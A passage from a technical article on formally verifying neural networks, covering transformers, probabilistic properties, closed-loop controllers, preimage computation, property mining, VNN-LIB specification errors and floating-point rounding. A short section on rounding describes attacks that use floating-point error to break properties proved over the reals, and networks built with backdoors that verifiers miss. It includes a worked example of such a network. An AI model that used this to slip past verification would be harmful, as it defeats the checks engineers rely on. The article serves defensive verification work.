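contains the same points and has an area of only 0.4. For a solver that accepts only ordinary boxes, we can put the rotation into an extra first layer. In the experiments, regions built from rephrasings were both easier to verify and more likely to contain new sentences than regions built from geometry alone. Casadio and colleagues attribute this partly to their size and partly to their shape.

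A region can also contain sentences that don't belong there. For example, a language model rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If the new sentence's vector lies in the verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier gets it wrong. The user therefore has to trust the embedding function, which the proof doesn't cover.

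Regions with few sentences can still be worth verifying. Suppose a classifier receives one vector per word, and each word in a 20-word film review has four acceptable synonyms. The review then has 5^20, or about 95 trillion, versions. If we draw a box around the five vectors for each position, a single query covers all of them. The boxes also contain vectors that match no word, but enlarging the precondition this way is safe because a property proved for the boxes also holds for every version of the review.

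### Transformers and large language models

Language models are transformers, which are harder for solvers than ReLU networks because they are not piecewise linear. Their attention layers multiply values that both depend on the input, and apply a softmax. Solvers can still bound these operations with linear functions, but in the 2025 competition even the best tool failed on many instances with very small vision transformers, and large language models are far bigger, with billions of parameters.

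Besides the difficulty of size, hardly any of the requirements people have for a language model's answers can be written as linear properties. Linear properties can describe small text classifiers and single steps of a language model. The model returns a score for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, so "the next token is 'No'" is an ordinary linear postcondition, with 49,999 inequalities for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. "The answer contains no dangerous instructions" cannot be written this way because it concerns the meaning of a whole text. An answer of 200 tokens also takes 200 runs of the network, each depending on the tokens chosen before.

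### At most 1% of inputs

The requirement "the network fails on at most 1% of inputs" doesn't fit the form of a precondition and a postcondition. A single counterexample refutes a property of that form, but this requirement allows some failures. Two copies of the network are enough to check monotonicity, but no fixed number of copies is enough to check a percentage. Seshia and colleagues therefore class average-case robustness and many fairness requirements as probabilistic properties of a whole collection of runs.

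The claim also depends on how often each input occurs. On the square 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 2, 1 ≤ x2 ≤ 3, the maximum network violates y ≤ 2.5 where x2 > 2.5, so its failure rate is 25% if all points are equally likely. If x2 is spread evenly between 1 and 2.6, the rate is 0.1/1.6, or about 6%. A precondition defines which inputs are allowed but not how likely they are. Socrates, however, lets users require that no more than 10% of inputs violate a property, according to *Vehicle* (2022), which compares specification languages.

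An ordinary solver can still help if we divide the input region and add up the results. For the property y ≤ 2.6, with all points of the square equally likely, we can cut the square into four horizontal strips of height 0.5. The solver proves the property for the lower three, so the failure rate is at most 25%. If we then cut the top strip at x2 = 2.75, the solver can prove that the property fails everywhere in the upper half, so the rate is at least 12.5%. Further cuts bring both bounds closer to the true rate of 20%. With hundreds of inputs, this method needs far too many pieces.

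Random testing avoids that problem. If the true failure rate is 1% or more, the chance that n independent random inputs all pass is at most 0.99^n, which drops below 5% at n = 299. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million with the same confidence takes about 3 million tests. The number of tests doesn't depend on the size of the network, but the result applies only to the distribution the tests came from, so it doesn't help against an attacker who looks for the rare failures.

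Such a test can also pass a network that it should have failed. Casadio and colleagues report that probabilistic verifiers usually have a 0.01% risk of giving a wrong verdict, and reaching that level in our example would take 917 tests. The 0.01% refers to the reliability of the verdict and the 1% to the network. Papers on robustness often report a third percentage, the share of boxes around chosen examples that a solver could verify. Each box is an ordinary property, and the percentage does not directly measure how the network behaves on inputs outside the boxes.

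A network can meet a fairness requirement on pairs of inputs and still violate one on rates. Suppose a bank's network approves exactly those applicants who earn more than 40,000, regardless of gender. It passes the two-copy check from the previous section. But if 60% of men and 30% of women earn that much, it violates demographic parity, which requires the same approval rate for both groups.

### A controller in a loop

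The cruise-control property from an earlier section limits the suggested acceleration to between −3 and 1. A network that always outputs 1 satisfies this property but makes the car hit the one in front. To rule this out, we need a property of the closed loop, in which the network's output changes the car's motion and the new motion becomes the network's next input.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a friendly competition for such systems, with four tools and 12 benchmarks. In its cruise-control benchmark, the car in front suddenly slows down. The initial positions and speeds lie in a box, and for the next 5 seconds the distance must satisfy

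distance ≥ 10 + 1.4 × own speed.

Both conditions are linear. The difficulty comes from the motion between them, because the network sets a new acceleration every 0.1 seconds and the equations of motion include air drag, which grows with the square of the speed. All four tools proved the property in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds.

The tools calculate a set that contains every state the system can reach in one control period, then use it as the starting set for the next, so any overestimate carries over. If each period widened the set by 5%, it would be about 11 times too wide after 50 periods. A good controller counteracts this by pulling different states together, but long runs remain difficult. In one benchmark, a cart balances a pole for 10 seconds and the network runs 500 times, once every 0.02 seconds. CORA proved the property only after shrinking each side of the starting box to 40% of its length,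 which leaves 2.6% of the volume.

VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, advises pilots to climb or descend. In its benchmark, the intruder starts 129 to 133 ft below an aircraft that is descending towards the intruder's altitude. After each of the next ten seconds, the two must be more than 100 ft apart vertically. The pilot may choose how strongly to follow the advice, and the tools simplified this by fixing one of two strategies.

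| Initial descent | Pilot chooses the middle acceleration | Pilot chooses the acceleration closest to the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Holds | Holds |
| 22.5 ft/s | Holds | Violated |
| 25.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |
| 28.5 ft/s | Violated | Violated |

The networks did not cause the results in the last two rows. At 25.5 ft/s, the aircraft would descend 51 ft in two seconds. The strongest upward acceleration in the benchmark, a third of gravity, reduces this by about 21.5 ft. An aircraft that starts 129 ft above the intruder is then at most 99.5 ft above it, whatever the advice. This is not a near collision, because that also requires a horizontal distance below 500 ft. The aircraft start 25 seconds away from losing their horizontal separation, so at least 15 seconds remain when the check ends.

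The nonlinear requirement in the spacecraft-docking benchmark is that speed must not exceed 0.2 plus a small multiple of the distance to the target. No tool has solved the benchmark as stated, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinearity. The lack of margin probably matters too. Some starting states have a speed of 0.396 and a limit of 0.403, so overestimating the speed by 2% is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach proved the requirement, but only after halving the range of starting velocities. CORA had a different problem, as its reachable set grew uncontrollably.

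A closed-loop result also depends on the model of the system around the network. Three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into the required range within half a second and keeps it there for the next half second. The fourth, immrax, found a violation because it modelled the controller as reacting continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds.

Every benchmark has a time limit, and without one the general question is undecidable. An invariant can nevertheless give a proof for unlimited time, as it did for Hoare's division program. Suppose a controller measures an error e and outputs u = ReLU(−e) − ReLU(e), and the next error is e′ = e + 0.5u. We only need to prove an ordinary property of one step:

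if −1 ≤ e ≤ 1, then −1 ≤ e′ ≤ 1.

It is true because u = −e, so e′ = 0.5e. An error that starts in this range never leaves it. For realistic systems, the main difficulty is finding a suitable region.

The competition's networks are small, with at most 12 inputs, and none receives a camera image. Proving that a car always stops for pedestrians would require a model of the car's motion and a renderer that produces the next camera image from the car's new position, and the proof would be only as reliable as those two components.

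## Computing or learning the condition instead of writing it

For every property so far, a person chose the precondition. Once the postcondition is fixed, a computer can work out the precondition instead, by finding every input for which the network satisfies it. This idea also comes from program verification. In 1975, Edsger Dijkstra introduced the weakest precondition of a program, which describes all starting states from which the program finishes and satisfies a given postcondition. Take this program, with the postcondition y ≤ 10:

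```
x := x + 1
y := 2 * x
```

We work backwards from the postcondition y ≤ 10. The last line sets y to 2x, so x must be at most 5 just before it runs. The line above adds 1 to x, so x must be at most 4 at the start. The weakest precondition is therefore x ≤ 4, which includes every starting value that works. Narrower conditions, such as 1 ≤ x ≤ 3, also guarantee the postcondition but exclude some of those values. A Hoare triple for this program and postcondition is true exactly when its precondition implies x ≤ 4.

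### Preimages

A network's weakest precondition is the set of all inputs whose output satisfies the postcondition, also called the preimage of the postcondition. A property holds exactly when its precondition lies inside this preimage.

The maximum network outputs at most 1 when neither input exceeds 1, so the preimage of y ≤ 1 is a single polytope:

x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1.

It outputs at least 1 when either input does, so the preimage of y ≥ 1 is a union:

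x1 ≥ 1 or x2 ≥ 1.

No single polytope describes this region. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give y = 1, but the point halfway between them gives 0.5, so the region isn't convex. Linear inequalities joined only by "and" can therefore describe only part of it. The condition x1 ≥ 1 guarantees y ≥ 1, and so does x1 + x2 ≥ 2, because the larger of two numbers is at least their average. Neither of these regions contains the other, and no such region contains all the others. So even for a network with three units, a list of linear constraints can fail to describe every input that satisfies the condition.

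For a ReLU network and linear postconditions, a finite union of polytopes can always express the precondition, by the closure argument from an earlier section. Forets and Schilling (2023) call this an old result in *The inverse problem for neural networks*.

### Exact preimages of aircraft networks

Matoba and Fleuret's *Exact Preimages of Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2020) computes these unions layer by layer, from the output back to the input. For an affine layer, the output condition A(Wx + a) ≤ b becomes the input condition AWx ≤ b − Aa, which again defines a polytope. A ReLU layer with n units can split each polytope into as many as 2^n pieces, one for each combination of on and off units.

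For the maximum network and y ≥ 1, this method returns three pieces:

x1 ≥ x2, x2 ≥ 0 and x1 ≥ 1,
x1 ≥ x2, x2 ≤ 0 and x1 ≥ 1,
x2 ≥ x1 and x2 ≥ 1.

The first two pieces could be one, but the method cuts along x2 = 0 because two units switch there. In larger networks, such unnecessary cuts accumulate.

Matoba and Fleuret wanted to know which states an aircraft could reach if it followed a network's advice. An earlier method divided the possible positions and headings into cells and assumed that any advisory the network gives somewhere in a cell could occur anywhere in it. Even with 8 million cells, about 1% have corners with different advisories, and the resulting errors can grow with each step. Computing exact preimages avoids these errors but takes exponential time in the worst case. The network in their plotted example has a single hidden layer of 16 units and is about 96% accurate.

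In *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) computed preimages for a full ACAS Xu network, but only on two-dimensional slices of its input space. They fixed both speeds and the intruder's heading and varied only the intruder's position. Across eight slices, the network had about 31,000 to 39,000 affine pieces, and each slice took 10 to 13 seconds. They also tried a method that finds one polytope per advisory in each cell of a grid. With 10,000 cells, it took more than two minutes and still missed parts of the preimage.

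### Approximate preimages

An under-approximation of a preimage contains only inputs whose outputs satisfy the postcondition, but may miss some of them. An over-approximation contains all such inputs, but may include others. Under-approximations are useful for finding inputs that are certain to give an acceptable output. If the postcondition describes dangerous outputs, an over-approximation is more useful, because every input outside it is certain not to produce one.

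*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) over-approximates the set of inputs that lead to a linearly constrained set of outputs. Its algorithm, INVPROP, uses the output condition to tighten the bounds on earlier layers, much as Ehlers's solver does, and repeats this several times. The paper reports that, in certain settings, the over-approximations are more than 2,500 times tighter than those of earlier work and are computed 2.5 times faster.

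Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PREMAP*, compute approximations of both kinds from linear bounds. The maximum network shows how, on the box 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 3, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 2 with the postcondition y ≥ 1. The preimage has an area of 5, since only the square where both inputs are below 1 is missing. For any α between 0 and 1, we can reuse the earlier lower bound

y ≥ αx1 + (1 − α)x2,

so every input for which the right-hand side is at least 1 belongs to the preimage. With α = 0, these are the inputs with x2 ≥ 1, which cover an area of 3, or 60% of the preimage. With α = 1, they are the inputs with x1 ≥ 1, which cover 80%, and no other α does better.

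PREMAP adjusts α to make the polytope as large as possible, whereas an ordinary solver adjusts it to improve the bound at the worst point. PREMAP then splits the box and does the same on each part. If we split our box at x1 = 1, setting α = 1 covers the whole right part, and setting α = 0 covers everything in the left part with x2 ≥ 1. The two pieces don't overlap, and together they make up the exact preimage.

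The tool stops when the approximation reaches a chosen coverage, which is the approximation's volume divided by the preimage's volume. Coverage is at most 1 for an under-approximation and at least 1 for an over-approximation.

| Network | Exact method | PREMAP, under-approximation | PREMAP, over-approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a parking space, 20 hidden units | 13 polytopes, 3,175 s | 4 polytopes, 1.1 s, coverage 0.945 | 4 polytopes, 1.1 s, coverage 1.081 |
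| VerticalCAS, 21 hidden units | 131 polytopes, 6,363 s | 15 polytopes, 10.8 s, coverage 0.908 | 1 polytope, 1.0 s, coverage 1.041 |
| Balancing a pole, 128 hidden units | too large | 66 polytopes, 30.6 s, coverage 0.755 | 22 polytopes, 11.5 s, coverage 1.246 |
| Steering a wingman aircraft, 512 hidden units | too large | 677 polytopes, 590 s, coverage 0.750 | 43 polytopes, 41.5 s, coverage 1.244 |

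The first two rows are averages over several outputs or networks, and the last two are for the largest input region tested. Zhang and colleagues estimated the coverage from random samples, but the guarantee for inputs inside an under-approximation doesn't depend on sampling.

Coverage is harder to interpret for images. When every pixel of a digit image could change by up to 0.09, PREMAP covered 75% of the preimage with 563 polytopes in about six minutes. But in 784 dimensions, the box for changes of up to 0.08 has about 10^−40 of the volume of the box for 0.09. An under-approximation with 75% coverage could therefore leave out every image in the smaller box, including the original.

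High coverage doesn't prove robustness either, because coverage is estimated by sampling, and the samples could all miss a small region of counterexamples. For changes of up to 0.04, PREMAP took 3 seconds to find two polytopes that covered the whole box according to this estimate, while α,β-CROWN returned no result in 267 seconds.

Volume is the right measure for the previous section's percentage requirements, provided that all inputs in the region are equally likely. Zhang and colleagues tested VerticalCAS on a region of inputs where one aircraft climbs, the other descends, and "clear of conflict" is the correct advice. Six polytopes were enough to show that the network gives this advice for at least 90.8% of the region. The polytopes don't overlap, so the tool can add up their volumes.

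### Mining properties from a network

Calculating a preimage requires a postcondition. Property mining looks for the precondition and the postcondition together, usually by finding regularities in examples and then trying to prove them with a solver. Gopinath and colleagues did this with activation patterns in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

Suppose we run the maximum network on a few hundred random inputs and record which units are on. Whenever the first unit is on, the output equals x1. This suggests the property

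if the first unit is on, then y = x1,

which is true for every input, as the background section showed. The unit is on when x1 ≥ x2, so we have recovered half the definition of the maximum without knowing what the network was for.

A pattern that fixes fewer units covers more inputs, but in a deeper network, a pattern that leaves earlier units free may not describe a single polytope. Jin and colleagues object that a later method of this kind, by Geng and colleagues, depends on the network's architecture and has difficulty with larger models.

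### AutoSpec

AutoSpec, a system by Jin and colleagues, learns properties from labelled data instead of from the network. It trains a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data by comparing one input with a threshold, such as "x1 ≤ 0.5". The splits leading to each leaf define a box, which becomes a precondition. For classification, the postcondition is the most common label in the box. For numerical outputs, it is the interval within one standard deviation of the mean. If the outputs in a box are normally distributed, about a third of them violate this postcondition.

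AutoSpec evaluates the whole set of properties on held-out data. Precision is the share of covered data points whose label satisfies the postcondition. Recall is the number of these satisfying points divided by the sum of that number and the number of uncovered points. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are. The table compares AutoSpec with human-written properties and two simpler methods, one using a regular grid of boxes and the other drawing a box around each cluster of inputs.

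| Task | Inputs | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points on a spiral | 2 | Grid | 94.9% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| | | AutoSpec | 99.3% | 100% | 99.6% |
| Network throughput | 4 | Human | 89.6% | 38.9% | 54.2% |
| | | Grid | 77.6% | 99.5% | 87.2% |
| | | AutoSpec | 71.9% | 99.97% | 83.6% |
| Intrusion detection | 78 | Clusters | 89.0% | 99.0% | 93.7% |
| | | AutoSpec | 99.96% | 100% | 99.98% |
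| Radio beam selection | 4,096 | Clusters | 38.1% | 10.7% | 16.7% |
| | | AutoSpec | 43.2% | 100% | 60.4% |

Jin and colleagues report that AutoSpec's F1 is on average 68% higher than the next best method's. Almost all of this advantage comes from beam selection, where both methods do poorly. The grid does slightly better on throughput, but it ran out of time on intrusion detection, where ten divisions per input would require 10^78 boxes. AutoSpec's high recall is less impressive than it looks, because the leaves of a decision tree cover the whole input space unless AutoSpec discards some of them.

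The human-written properties had the highest precision on throughput but covered few cases. They predict the next value from the last four, on a scale from 0 to 9. For example, after 0, 2, 4 and 6, the next value should be 8.

AutoSpec also certifies a lower bound on each property's accuracy. With 50,000 data points, an observed accuracy of 97% gives a certified lower bound of 96.45% at 95% confidence. But this accuracy counts every point outside the box as correct, so a box that contains 100 of the 50,000 points and is wrong about all of them still has an accuracy of 99.8%. The bound also assumes that the property was fixed before anyone looked at the data, but AutoSpec derives it from the same data. In later tests, at least 97% of the properties from every method met their certified accuracy, including the inaccurate ones for beam selection, so these tests do little to show which properties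 are worth using.

Together, AutoSpec's properties are close to a second model, like the detector that Xie and colleagues used as a definition. Checking a network against them shows where its output conflicts with a decision tree. In one experiment, a small network that predicts throughput failed this check by predicting a large drop when throughput had been rising steadily, which looks like a real fault. However, about 28% of the measured throughput values in the evaluation data also violate AutoSpec's properties, so even a perfect predictor would often fail.

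### What a network does and what it should do

A condition computed from a network describes what the network does, which may differ from what it should do. If the network wrongly advises a left turn in some situations, the preimage of "left" includes those situations. Verifying the same network against this preimage can't reveal the fault, because the property is true by construction.

Learning from data avoids this circularity only if the labels come from a source other than the network's own outputs, such as measurements. Even independent labels can be wrong, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that noisy or biased data can produce incorrect properties.

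A computed condition is still useful if someone compares it with what they expected. When Sotoudeh and Thakur plotted the preimages of the five ACAS Xu advisories, they found a band behind and to the left of the own aircraft where the network advised a weak left turn, towards the intruder. They removed almost all of the band by changing five weights. Another repair, meant to make the advice more symmetrical, created a small new region of "strong right" in a slice they hadn't targeted. Matoba and Fleuret point to a similar oddity in an earlier, highly accurate network, where islands of "strong right" lie inside a region of "weak right", so a pilot could be told to turn less sharply and then more sharply again while the danger was decreasing.

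Engineers can also use these conditions to monitor a system in operation. A preimage helps when they need to account for the network's outputs in advance, for example if a planner should avoid all states in which the network would command a strong turn. It isn't needed to check the current output, which they can get by running the network. Kotha and colleagues also use their method to detect inputs unlike the training data. AutoSpec's intervals could trigger a fallback whenever a network's output lies outside them, but for throughput many of these alarms would be false.

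A third use is comparing versions of a network. We can compute a preimage for the old version and use it as the precondition for the new one. For the maximum network, this gives

if x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≤ 1, then y ≤ 1.

The second network from the background section violates this property slightly at (0, 1), where it outputs about 1.07, and more at (−10, 1), where it outputs about 1.86. The earlier comparison of the two networks missed this larger difference because it covered only the square 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 2, 1 ≤ x2 ≤ 3. The new check shows that the networks disagree, but someone still has to decide which is right and whether an input like x1 = −10 can occur.

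## Checking that the written property says what was meant

A solver checks the property as written in the query file, even if a mistake has made it differ from the intended one. Some mistakes make the solver report "holds" for any network, and this result looks the same as a real proof. Tests that take a few minutes catch most of these mistakes.

| Fault | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The precondition contradicts itself | Every postcondition "holds", usually at once | Ask the solver for any allowed input |
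| The file describes the wrong failure | A "counterexample" with an acceptable output, or "holds" for a bad network | Try cases known to be good and bad |
| Inputs have the wrong scale or order | The solver's inputs make no physical sense | Convert one back into physical units |
| The precondition is much narrower than real use | "Holds", but for situations that hardly occur | Count how much operating data it covers |
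| The solver ignores rounding | The deployed network's output differs from the solver's | Run the deployed network on the solver's inputs |

### Preconditions that no input satisfies

If no input satisfies the precondition, the property is true of every network. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true. Suppose someone swaps the two bounds on x2 in the example property:

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
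(assert (<= X_0 2.0))
(assert (>= X_1 3.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
(assert (> Y_0 3.0))
```

No number is both at least 3 and at most 1, so the solver finds no counterexample and reports a proof. Running the query again without its last line reveals the fault, because the solver should then return an allowed input but can't. Mixed units cause the same fault, for example if a distance has a lower bound of 55,947.691 in feet and an upper bound of 0.68 in scaled numbers.

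If the precondition is a union, each part needs its own test that it contains an allowed input. Property 6 of ACAS Xu uses two boxes, one for intruders on the left and one for intruders on the right. If one box is empty by mistake, a test of the whole union still finds an allowed input in the other, even though the solver never examines one side.

When a precondition also restricts the outputs, for instance by requiring high confidence, the query must still include the network. The COMPAS check for confidence above 99.9% would pass trivially if the network never reached that confidence.

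A region can also be much smaller than intended without being empty. Minimising and maximising each input over the precondition shows the range that input can actually take. In the version 1.0 query that Roy and colleagues print as an illustration, every input shown has lower and upper bounds of 0.0, so it can take only that value. This is harmless in an illustration, but in a real file, such bounds on every input would reduce a proof about a region to a test of one point.

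### Files that describe the wrong failure

VNN-LIB files describe a violation, but a beginner may well write the requirement itself, `(<= Y_0 3.0)`, in the last line. For the maximum network, the solver then reports a violation at an input such as (1, 1), where the output is 1. This mistake is easy to notice because the "counterexample" meets the requirement. A worse error is that, with the same file, the solver reports "holds" only if no allowed input meets the requirement, so it verifies a network that is wrong everywhere.

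A half-finished negation is more dangerous still. The requirement 1 ≤ y ≤ 3 fails if y < 1 or y > 3, but someone might write:

```
(assert (< Y_0 1.0))
(assert (> Y_0 3.0))
```

Both lines must hold at once, which is impossible, so every network passes. The digit example from an earlier section can go wrong in a similar way. If the nine comparisons are written on separate lines without "or", a counterexample must give all nine other labels a score at least as high as the score of 7. A network that changes its answer from 7 to 1 but ranks 7 second would pass.

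The assertions are only arithmetic, so a short script can evaluate them on test cases without a solver. A case that violates the requirement must satisfy every assertion, and a case that meets it must break at least one. The outputs can be made up. For the requirement 1 ≤ y ≤ 3, we take an allowed input such as (1, 2) and try the outputs 0.5, 2 and 3.5. The first and last should satisfy all the assertions, and the middle one should not. With the faulty version above, none of the three satisfies them all. There should be one violating case for each way of failing, so the digit file needs nine, each with a different digit ahead of 7.

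A second test runs the solver on a network whose weights are all zero, so that its output always equals its final bias. With a bias of 3.5, the solver must report a violation, and with a bias of 2 it must report that the property holds. The first run would also expose a contradictory precondition.

### Wrong units and wrong order

A wrongly scaled or ordered precondition is usually satisfiable, so it passes the tests above. For example, ACAS Xu property 1 is meant to describe a fast own aircraft and a slow intruder. If the bounds on the two normalized speeds are swapped, the box instead describes an own speed of 100 to 155 ft/s and an intruder speed of 1,140 to 1,200 ft/s in physical units. All these values are legal, so no tool reports an error, but the solver checks almost the reverse of the intended situation.

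Someone who knows the requirement can see this from a single input returned by the solver, once it is converted back. For an image network, the equivalent test is to display the input as a picture, which would immediately show a transposed digit.

The conversion has to match the one in the deployed program. Some network files include scaling layers and others expect scaled inputs, so an engineer can easily scale twice or not at all. The engineer can check this by running a recorded input through the whole deployed program and through the network file with the query's scaling, then comparing the outputs.

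### Preconditions that rarely apply

The box for property 1 contains about 0.02% of the volume of all allowed ACAS Xu inputs. This is not a flaw in itself, because the property is meant to cover only one situation. But volume is a poor measure of how often a property applies in operation, since inputs from some regions may never occur and inputs from others may occur every day. A better measure is the share of recorded operating inputs that satisfy the precondition. If 40 of a team's 10,000 recorded encounters lie in a property's box, the proof covers 0.4% of that record.

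If the precondition consists of small regions around the training examples, it covers all the training data by construction, so its coverage needs to be measured on new data. For images, that coverage is often close to zero, because two photographs of the same object nearly always differ by more than 0.05 in at least one pixel.

Low coverage is not always a reason to enlarge the precondition, because a larger region may produce counterexamples that never occur in operation. Even when coverage is high, the few inputs left out may include the dangerous cases, so each one is worth inspecting individually. The deployed program can also check the precondition before each call to the network and record every input that fails, so engineers know when the proof doesn't apply.

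### The embedding gap

Unit errors belong to a wider problem, the embedding gap, which an earlier section described for sentences. Cordeiro and colleagues describe it for programs in general. A program works with objects such as speeds, switches or sentences, while a network works with vectors of numbers. An embedding function e turns the objects into a vector, the network f processes it, and an unembedding function u turns the result back into something the program can use. To prove that the whole program is safe, one has to prove three statements:

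- The network f has a property in terms of vectors.
- If f has that property, then the combination of e, f and u has a property in terms of the problem.
- If the combination has that property, the program is safe.

The solver proves only that the network satisfies the written property. An error in units or order makes that property differ from the intended one, and the solver cannot detect the error because the query file doesn't contain e or u.

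As with sentences, the written property can differ from what was meant even if every conversion is correct, because many vectors correspond to no object. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a "yes" or "no" input, represented as 1 or 0. A query can require x = 0 or x = 1, but verification takes much more computation with each "or", and ten such inputs have 1,024 combinations. The usual shortcut is to require 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 instead. A proof for this interval covers both answers, but a counterexample may have a value such as x = 0.97, which means neither "yes" nor "no".

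### Compiling a statement in physical terms

The specification language Vehicle lets users write the property in terms of the problem and include e and u in it. Daggitt and colleagues describe how its compiler produces the queries. They distinguish user variables, which appear in the requirement, from network variables, which stand for the network's inputs and outputs. VNN-LIB allows only network variables, so the compiler has to eliminate the user variables.

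Suppose a network controls a fan from two temperatures, a and b, in degrees Celsius. It receives x0 = (a + b)/200 and x1 = (a − b)/20, and its output y is the fan speed in thousands of revolutions per minute. The requirement is:

for all a and b, if 60 ≤ a ≤ 80 and 60 ≤ b ≤ 80, then 1000y ≥ 2000.

The compiler first negates the statement, since a solver searches for violations. It now asks whether there are an a and a b within these limits with 1000y < 2000. It then solves the equations for the user variables:

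a = 100x0 + 10x1 and b = 100x0 − 10x1.

Substituting these leaves only network variables. In VNN-LIB 2.0, after a line with the version number, the query is:

```
(declare-network fan
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= (+ (* 100.0 X[0]) (* 10.0 X[1])) 60.0))
(assert (<= (+ (* 100.0 X[0]) (* 10.0 X[1])) 80.0))
(assert (>= (- (* 100.0 X[0]) (* 10.0 X[1])) 60.0))
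(assert (<= (- (* 100.0 X[0]) (* 10.0 X[1])) 80.0))
(assert (< (* 1000.0 Y[0]) 2000.0))
```

A box in the temperatures becomes a diamond in the network's inputs. Someone writing the file by hand might instead use the box around the diamond, 0.6 ≤ x0 ≤ 0.8 and −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, which has twice the area. That box contains the point (0.6, 1), where a is 70 but b is 50, outside the intended range. The same equations convert counterexamples back into temperatures. If the solver returns (0.7, 0.5), the temperatures are 75 and 65 degrees.

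The user no longer has to negate the property by hand or convert every bound, which removes two sources of error. The user can still get e wrong, but writes it only once, in a form that a colleague can check. Daggitt and colleagues note that other languages for network properties generally can't include such normalisation steps.

Solving the equations in the ordinary way takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inputs, or about 480 million steps for a 784-pixel digit image. The compiler avoids this by treating whole blocks of inputs as single variables where it can, and its running time grew linearly with the number of inputs on the tested specifications. It can't handle specifications that alternate "for all" and "there is", and it must be able to solve the equations for the user variables. With a linear equation solver, for example, it can only handle linear conversions.

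### Real numbers and floating point

Even a correctly written property may describe a network that differs from the one computers run. Most solvers treat a network's numbers as exact reals, but computers usually run networks with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have about seven significant decimal digits, and round the result of each operation.

The maximum network computes the maximum of any two numbers in exact arithmetic, but not always in floating point. For example, at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −16,777,216, the first unit should output 16,777,216.5, but 32-bit floating-point numbers of this size are 2 apart, so the computer rounds it to 16,777,216. The network then subtracts 16,777,216 and outputs 0 instead of 0.5.

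An attacker can exploit rounding errors to violate a property that has been proved. Cordeiro and colleagues report that Jia and Rinard designed an algorithm that searches for floating-point counterexamples to properties that solvers had proved over the reals. Zombori and colleagues built networks with hidden backdoors that a verifier cannot detect if it does not account for numerical precision.

A small example, not taken from either work, shows how a false proof can arise. With c = 16,777,216, add three terms to the maximum network:

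y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2) + [ReLU(x1 + c) − c − ReLU(x1)].

In exact arithmetic, the bracket is zero whenever x1 ≥ 0, so a solver can prove y ≤ 3 on the usual square. But at (1.5, 3), the computer rounds x1 + c to c + 2, so the bracket becomes 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the network outputs 3.5.

The result also depends on the order of the additions. If the computer adds the terms from left to right but subtracts ReLU(x1) before c, the output is 2. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX doesn't specify the order of operations in enough detail. They also note that parallel hardware, fused layers and automatic choices between algorithms can all change the result. In one study they cite, repeating the same training run on different platforms changed a network's accuracy by 2.9%.

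Ordinary networks have no such enormous weights, and their rounding errors are usually tiny. A property that holds with a comfortable margin will probably still hold despite these errors, but this isn't proven. Running the deployed network on random inputs can reveal a large discrepancy but can't rule one out. A few tools take rounding into account. PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound for floating-point arithmetic, in a description reproduced by Kaulen and colleagues. Converting the network to integers removes some of the problems but requires different verification methods. Software verifiers could in principle check the code that actually runs, but its size and complexity make this difficult, according to Cordeiro and colleagues.

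### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

Rounding also affects reported violations. Wu told participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* (November 2025) that some inputs violated a property on one machine but not on another. This is why the competition had the second scoring mentioned earlier, which accepted counterexamples within a tolerance of 0.000001, whereas the main scoring allowed no tolerance.

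The tolerance swapped fifth and sixth place. NNV fell from 796.4 points to 697.3, while nnenum barely changed, from 740.3 to 740.8. NNV lost points because the second scoring accepted more counterexamples from other tools, so 19 of NNV's "holds" verdicts counted as wrong. SobolBox changed the most, with its incorrect results rising from 55 to 437.

A higher count doesn't show that all these verdicts were wrong, because the tolerance changes what counts as a violation. On the square, the maximum network satisfies y ≤ 3 and reaches exactly 3 at (0, 3). With a small tolerance, this input counts as a violation even though the property holds. Ladner and colleagues raise the same objection, noting that two contradictory answers could in principle both be accepted as correct.

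The 2026 rules therefore allow no tolerance on the inputs. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool still gets full points, but its counterexample can't be used to penalise a tool that reported "holds". So in the example above, both tools would get 10 points for opposite verdicts. The organisers also fixed the software versions for running the networks, which makes the decisions reproducible. They acknowledge that cases very close to the boundary may still depend on the implementation.

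Engineers should run every counterexample on the hardware that the network will use. A counterexample that no longer violates the property there may be harmless, but it shows that the property holds with almost no margin at that input.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 changes

Some of these faults are possible because version 1.0 of VNN-LIB left so much unspecified. Version 2.0 came out on 14 December 2025. In a paper that followed in May 2026, Roy and colleagues identified four defects in version 1.0.

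| Defect in version 1.0 | Answer in version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| No formal syntax, so solvers accept incompatible variants | A formal grammar, with ready-made parsers |
| One network with one input and one output | Several networks, inputs and outputs, and access to hidden layers |
| No number types | A declared type for every variable, such as `float32` or `real` |
| No semantics, so nobody can prove that a tool reads a query correctly | A mathematical definition of what each query means |

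Users can now name several networks in one file and compare their outputs directly. If two networks have the same structure but different weights, as after retraining, users can declare them "isomorphic" so that the solver can reuse information about one when analyzing the other.

Access to hidden layers makes it possible to ask about individual units. The previous section mined the property "if the first unit is on, then y = x1" from the maximum network. A query for a counterexample could be:

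```
(declare-network maximum
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-hidden Z real [3] "relu_out")
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (> Z[0] 0.0))
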